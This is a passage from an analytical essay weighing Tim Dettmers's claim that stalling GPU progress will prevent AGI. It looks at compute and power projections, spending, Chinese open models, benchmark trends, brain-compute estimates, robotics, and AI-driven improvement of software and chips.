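- the capacity to manufacture chips;
- the amount of training data;
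- the "latency wall", a limit on speed that comes from unavoidable delays within the training computation, which more chips can't remove.

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. Starting from Grok 4, developers would reach that scale in late 2029 if compute grew fourfold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 2.6-fold a year. If chips stalled and spending followed 2026 trends, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year and developers would reach that scale in about 2036.

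At 8-bit precision and DeepSeek-V3's 20% utilization, a GB300 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, or 1.6 × 10^22 in six months. Completing such a run in that time with today's chips would take 12.7 million GB300s. At $42,000 each, they would cost about $530 billion, and the GPUs alone would draw about 18 gigawatts. In January 2026, all the world's AI chips together required just over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

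If performance per dollar improved 49% a year for four more years, the chips for the run would cost about $110 billion. Data-centre records suggest that computing power per watt has improved by roughly 43% a year, since computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) while power capacity has doubled every ten (2.3-fold). After four more years at that rate, the GPUs for the same run would need about 4 gigawatts. If chips stalled instead, developers would need five times as much money and four times as much electricity.

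Epoch AI's later work is consistent with this. A paper from April 2025 projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that power looked like the most likely constraint. A study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's summary. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers it feasible for compute, investment and energy use to keep growing exponentially until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

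One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every ten months from that level, it would reach 9 gigawatts around the middle of 2029. Companies can build a data centre in less than two years, but connecting it to the grid can take longer, because the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load and often has to build new ones. Some developers install gas turbines on the site instead, but these require air-pollution permits. Such delays could slow the growth in power capacity even if money and fuel were plentiful.

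Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because some of its suppliers of computing capacity delivered late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, still expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher prices for memory and storage.

Paying more for the same memory adds no compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose memory makes up 20% of a server's cost and its price quadruples. The server then costs 60% more, and a dollar buys 37% less computing power. That would more than cancel a year in which chips improved by 49%. Some of the growth in capital spending in 2026 therefore reflects higher prices, and the figure of 2.6-fold growth in compute may be too high for a company that pays the new prices in full.

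### What the budgets say about further scaling

Large budgets are good evidence that companies expect to make money from AI chips, but weaker evidence that they expect to make money from larger training runs, because the same chips can run existing models. Dettmers himself calls the build-out reasonable partly for that reason.

Demand for running models seems strong enough to explain much of the spending. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and GPU rental prices rose during the year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training, experiments and running models each used about a third of AI's electricity. Amazon and Google justify their budgets to investors mainly by citing demand from cloud customers, and Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence from either company in October.

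Competition can also keep spending high. A company that expects only modest returns may still build data centres if it fears losing customers to a rival that builds more. Scenarica argues that stopping would cost these companies more than continuing.

The budgets are only weak evidence that larger training runs still bring big gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies would be 90% likely to spend this much if larger runs did bring big gains, and 70% likely if they only expected more people to use existing models. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should then raise the chance of further gains from scale from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

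The size of individual data centres is more informative. Companies can serve users from many sites, but a large training run is easier when the chips are close together. A company that only wanted to serve more users would have less reason to build ever larger sites, so the rapid growth of the largest ones is some evidence that developers expect bigger training runs to pay off. It isn't conclusive, since large sites may also be cheaper to build and run per chip.

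### Smaller laboratories with less hardware

Dettmers worries that hardware could become a liability, partly because of small laboratories such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2 Thinking he preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. He adds that better serving software could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own models, and that Chinese developers could switch to Huawei's chips to serve users.

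Chinese laboratories have far less hardware than American ones. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Yet their models aren't far behind. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. It separately found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose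 those benchmarks, so they probably favor its model.

A short lag doesn't show that scale is unimportant, because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose that leaders increase their training compute fivefold a year, and that everyone's methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute at the frontier then grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's level after ln 5 / ln 15 years, or about seven months, and one with half the compute after about three. The measured lags are thus what one would expect from laboratories with two to five times less compute. (Multiplying the two rates may count some progress twice. With slower growth, the same lag would imply a smaller disadvantage.)

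Followers have other advantages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that once one lab has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI still thinks imitation probably isn't enough to close the gap.

Moonshot's choices also suggest that scale matters. Its Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4 and was by far the largest open model when it came out. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an expert named Chan as saying that Chinese laboratories talk about their lack of compute "all the time".

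The commercial threat is more serious than the technical one. By July 2026, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Except for the hardest tasks, customers have little reason to pay for the best model when they can get nearly the same quality for much less a few months later.

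Cheap open models would hurt GPU owners much less than the laboratories, because someone still has to run the models. Chan notes that when a developer releases a model openly, other companies can serve it on hardware they have already bought. But the laboratories need revenue to pay for their next training runs. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls open models "inherently decelerationist", a comment that Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses in connection with the economics of the build-out. If a lead of a few months no longer earns back the cost of the training run that produced it, developers may stop scaling even though they can still buy the chips.

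## Whether slower hardware would prevent AGI

Dettmers concludes that AGI will never arrive because he expects scaling to end before developers reach it. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling had one or two years left, so people can already begin to check that timeline. But nobody knows how much computing AGI requires.

### Progress since December 2025

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released the day after Dettmers published his essay, scores 155. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September.

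The top score therefore rose by 12 points in about nine months, or roughly 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 had been 14 points a year, so the pace hasn't slowed. But the gains came in bursts. The top score rose by less than one point from late April to the end of August, and someone who looked only at those months might have concluded that AI had plateaued.

METR's time horizons also show fast progress. An AI agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. These horizons are approaching the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

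METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, a five-hour horizon in November 2025 would have reached about 22 hours by the time Astra came out, so the tests can no longer distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every new model.

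Scores on other tests are also near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system works out unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, measured only 62.7% with its standard setup, and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

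All of this is consistent with Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling. That period runs until December 2027 at the latest, so the forecast implies better models in 2026. It will look wrong if developers are still getting large gains from larger training runs in 2028.

### Where the gains came from

The improvement in AI models doesn't by itself show that scaling caused it. Scores on the index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which are trained and used in a new way, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less compute to train.

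DeepSeek's models are another example. V4-Pro scored 149 in April 2026, and an August version scored 155, about the same as the world's best model had scored the previous December. The August version's name suggests that DeepSeek trained the same model further rather than building a larger one, though it may still have spent a lot of compute on that.

Dettmers himself provides a small example, having improved a coding agent without training a larger model. In a January 2026 post, he describes his first work on coding agents, with a model of 8 billion parameters that could fix almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised the score from 0% to 7%. Making sure that the model always closed its commands properly raised it to 14%, and further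 changes of this kind raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached at the time.

These cases support his view that research can achieve more than scale, but they make it harder for him to argue that progress stops when scaling does. They don't show that scale is unimportant, because the leading developers increased their compute, improved their methods and collected better data at the same time. OpenAI attributes Astra to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed or how much compute it used.

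### Four possible conclusions

Suppose that Dettmers is right and scaling slows sharply by the end of 2027. What follows depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer can double it by using twice as many operations or by finding a method that needs half as many. There are four conclusions one could draw, and each needs a different extra premise:

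- AGI never arrives. This is true only if AGI needs more effective compute than people will ever be able to assemble, and if no other kind of computer or method can make up the difference.
- AGI arrives later. For this, AGI only has to need more effective compute than developers have when scaling slows, while effective compute keeps growing towards that level.
- AGI arrives but few people can use it. Here developers can afford to train it, but each hour of its work takes so many chips that it can do only a small part of the world's work.
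- AGI arrives only through new methods. In this case, no amount of training with today's methods would produce it.

Dettmers argues that AGI will never be built, but most of his evidence supports the weaker conclusion that progress will slow because each step costs more than the last. To rule out AGI, he would have to say how far away it is and show that the remaining steps cost more than people can afford.

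He came closest to this in his older forum comments, posted as tim_dettmers. He thought that another hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and that anything more was wishful thinking. He argued that chips would soon reach their limits and that the speed of light and slow networks would cap the useful size of a cluster. He saw quantum computing as the only way past these limits. If the overhead of error correction grew slowly enough as the machines got bigger, he thought quantum computers could overtake ordinary ones around 2035. If not, he put the chance of AGI at zero. But he gave no estimate of how much capability AGI needs, so even a firm limit of a hundredfold wouldn't show that AGI is out of reach.

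He described something like the third conclusion in another January 2026 post. He writes that even an agent that can do any task can't do them all at once, because the number of GPUs is finite, so people would still have to decide which tasks to use them for. He uses this to argue that agents won't eliminate most jobs, and the argument holds even if AGI exists.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues for the fourth. According to this essay, AI needs more than 2,500 times as much data or experience as a person to learn the same skill, and hardly anyone claims the gap will close soon. If learning efficiently is part of what makes intelligence general, a larger training run compensates for this weakness but doesn't remove it. A stall in GPU performance would then matter mainly because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

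### How long a compute slowdown could delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two parts. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The second part describes research. Algorithmic efficiency improves faster when developers spend more compute on experiments, E, and more slowly as the easy ideas run out:

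dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, all the growth in the time horizon traces back to compute:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The constant ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If developers also use ten times the compute for experiments, the better methods they find make the horizon about 7.7 times as long in total.

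Whitfill and colleagues checked the first part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods at different sizes, so differences in the horizon should come from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for models that had too much or too little data for their size. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizon from other benchmarks for most of the models, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

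The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, as reported by The Information. On that projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay even for week-long tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

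Whitfill and colleagues assume that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025, so a stall in chip progress would add to these delays. Under their rule, if spending grows 77% a year, as in 2026, a stall reduces the growth in compute from 2.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and each doubling of the horizon takes 1.7 times as long. If spending grows only 23% a year, a stall makes each doubling take almost three times as long.

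If both chips and budgets stopped improving, the growth rate would fall towards zero, but progress wouldn't stop. For example, if E is constant and β is 1, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same amount each year. A developer who doubled it in the first year would have three times the original level after two years and 11 times after ten. So even in a model where better methods depend entirely on compute, each doubling would take longer than the last but would still happen.

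Whitfill and colleagues' dates may be too late because they started from METR's older trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. If the horizon instead doubled every 131 days from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. This date is rough because 16 hours is at the edge of what METR can measure, but a slowdown in 2028 would delay fewer milestones if progress before then is faster.

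Forecasters disagree about whether compute growth will slow by then. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho that it will, because larger projects take longer to plan and build. Ord expects diminishing gains from reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI thinks exponential growth could feasibly continue until 2030, and Forethought thinks AI itself could speed up progress.

### How much more compute AGI might need

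Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so the table shows how long it would take to reach three multiples of today's level. It uses the growth rates from earlier sections: 77% a year for spending, 49% a year for chips, and either threefold or 26% a year for methods. Multiplying these yearly growth factors gives the growth in effective compute. For simplicity, the table assumes that training compute grows in step with yearly purchases of computing power.

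| Spending | Chips | Methods | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 77% a year | Improve 49% | Improve threefold | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Grows 77% a year | Stall | Improve threefold | 1.4 years | 4.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Flat | Improve 49% | Improve threefold | 1.5 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Flat | Stall | Improve threefold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 13 years |
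| Flat | Improve 49% | Improve 26% | 3.7 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| Flat | Stall | Improve 26% | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |

Stalled chips delay a thousandfold increase by less than a year in the first two rows and by 19 years in the last two. Slower hardware therefore matters most when spending has stopped growing and methods improve slowly.

Dettmers would presumably consider the last row the most realistic. He expects chips to stall and sees little room for better methods, and investors might well stop raising budgets if returns disappointed them. Even sixty years, though, would be a delay. His critics would choose one of the first three rows, where even a millionfold increase takes less than ten years.

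The numbers for a millionfold increase are the least reliable. Budgets can't grow 77% a year for long, and if the threefold rate of improvement in methods depends partly on larger training runs, the figures in the fourth row would move closer to those in the sixth.

### The human brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible on very little power. This rules out the broadest version of Dettmers's argument, that no physical system could perform the necessary computation, but it doesn't show that engineers can build such a system from silicon.

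In forum comments, Dettmers rules out a silicon copy of the brain because he expects it to overheat. He also rules out growing an artificial brain from living cells, because biologists would first have to understand the brain protein by protein, and the instruments for measuring proteins are too large to fit around them when they are tightly packed.

But engineers don't have to copy the brain to match its abilities. A GPU can sit in a large, well-cooled building and use a hundred times as much power as a brain. Dettmers accepts that a machine could exceed human computing power by exploiting physical dimensions in which brains are limited. He writes that such a machine might be superior in many ways, but so different from human talent that he wouldn't call it general. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as AGI.

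Whether silicon is far behind the brain depends on how much computing the brain does. The best-known estimates come from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods adds up the operations needed to reproduce what neurons and synapses do, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought that, with the right software, 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

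The table shows what these values would mean for a GB300, which peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. It assumes 10% utilization and uses Ibarra and colleagues' estimate of the owner's cost, $2.36 an hour.

| Operations per second | GB300s needed | Cost per hour | Operations in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.04 | $0.09 | 10^22 |
| 10^15 | 4 | $9 | 10^24 |
| 10^17 | 400 | $940 | 10^26 |
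| 10^21 | 4 million | $9.4 million | 10^30 |

If a human-level system needed 10^15 FLOP/s, it would cost less to run than most office workers in rich countries, though supply would be small at first. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15 million H100s. At 10% utilization, they could have run about 1.5 million such systems around the clock. If each system needed 10^17 FLOP/s, they could have run only 15,000, at $940 an hour each. AGI would then exist, but few people could use it, and a stall in chip performance would prolong that shortage.

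The energy comparison varies just as widely. At full speed, a GB300 does about 1.8 × 10^12 operations a second per watt. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, it is about 28 times as efficient. At 10^21, it would be about 28 million times as efficient, but at 10^13, the GPU would be more efficient.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adjusts Carlsmith's method to lower the estimate of computing needed, and concludes that one gaming GPU would probably be plenty to run a human-level AGI at human speed. It also estimates memory needs, which matter more to Dettmers's argument. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but by this estimate it has learned no more than about 100 billion bits of incompressible information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which a GB300 could read in less than two milliseconds. If every synapse needed its own byte, the total would be 100 terabytes,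 and reading it as quickly would take thousands of GPUs. The author lists reasons to doubt the conclusion, which is also far from what most people would infer from current models, since those need far more than 12.5 gigabytes of memory to perform at their best.

All these figures are for running a mind, and training one is a separate question. At 10^15 operations a second, a person's brain does about 10^24 operations by the age of 30. Grok 4 took 500 times as many to train and isn't AGI by any common definition. Perhaps the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith thought likely, or perhaps today's methods learn far less from each operation than the brain does. Counting from birth also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. If the main difference is in how brains learn, a better learning method could matter more than any plausible improvement in chips.

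### Physical work and the definition of AGI

Dettmers includes physical work in his definition of AGI, so even unlimited cheap computing might not produce AGI in his sense if robots remained too clumsy or too expensive. His points about robots don't apply if AGI is defined as covering only cognitive work.

There are good reasons to expect robots to come later. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that developers have records of how people do cognitive work, such as documents and meeting notes, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Forethought also expects robots to improve more slowly than either AI chips or algorithms. These differences in speed suggest that one kind of AGI will arrive later than the other, not that it will never arrive.

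Others think the delay would be short. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. But an engineer who designs a machine well on a screen can still be bad at assembling it, so the argument depends on how much "every remote job" includes. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a participant argued that AI capable of most knowledge work would speed up robotics research and attract enormous investment, then admitted that this was "handwaving". According to the same discussion, industries that rely heavily on physical labour make up more than a quarter of US GDP, so a definition of AGI that excludes physical work would leave out a large part of the economy.

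Dettmers's strongest point about robots is the cost of data, but developers have found ways to train robots with less of it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) describes robot models, such as Physical Intelligence's π₀ and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, that start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet. These models can already recognize objects, so developers need robot data mainly to teach movement. Other robot models start from models trained on video, which have learned how things fall and collide. According to a16z, NVIDIA's DreamZero can handle tasks and places that were not in its training data, and can learn from videos of people with only a little extra data. However, a16z invests in this kind of technology, and doing a new task is much easier than doing it reliably enough for a factory.

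Definitions of cognitive AGI also differ. In his forum comments, Dettmers wanted a system that never makes "silly" mistakes and always responds as reasonably as a competent person. He disagreed with most forecasts in the discussion, but wrote that his own would be close to another participant's if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. Fu seems to have a looser standard in mind. Together AI describes the goal as "generally useful AI" and cites work that models already do. Fu could be right that generally useful AI is coming even if Dettmers is right that a system matching people in everything is not.

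### AI that improves chips and software

A sufficiently capable AI might loosen the limits by doing the research itself. It would probably start with software, because researchers can test a new training method without waiting for a factory. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of algorithms doubles at least once a year, while the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years. Some people expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption, since compute is the only limit on research in their main model.

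An appendix to their paper shows the source of the disagreement. In its model, progress depends on both experiments and researchers. They cite estimates for OpenAI that weight researchers at 0.67 and experiments at 0.33. Multiplying 0.67 by λ/β (0.95) gives about 0.64, so doubling the number of researchers eventually makes algorithms 2^0.64, or about 1.6, times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI agents are the researchers, and that a method that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them:

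1. One doubling in efficiency doubles the number of agents.
2. The extra agents eventually find methods that make efficiency another 2^0.64 times as high.
3. That allows still more agents, who add a factor of 2^0.41 (0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41), and so on.

Each round adds less than the last. The rounds multiply to about 2^2.8, so the original doubling grows to an almost sevenfold gain before the process fades out. If the exponent were above 1 instead of 0.64, each round would add more than the last, and software could keep improving faster and faster on the same chips. The estimate comes from a single company and could easily be wrong. AI researchers may also differ from human ones, for example by choosing experiments that need less compute.

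Even the sevenfold gain would be useful, but agents and their experiments would still need GPUs and would compete for them. Dettmers also doubts that full automation is near. He writes that many of his friends at leading laboratories once expected AI to fully automate software engineering. Most have changed their minds, he says, because automating their own work proved difficult and kept raising new problems.

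AI-designed chips would take longer to help, because new designs have to be tested and manufactured, and factories take years to build. Conventional chips could in theory become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, and AI could help engineers achieve more of that improvement, or achieve it sooner. Dettmers replies that little of value remains to be found. If he is wrong about that, AI designers would be most valuable in the situation he predicts, where human engineers have used up the easy ideas and each further gain takes much more work.
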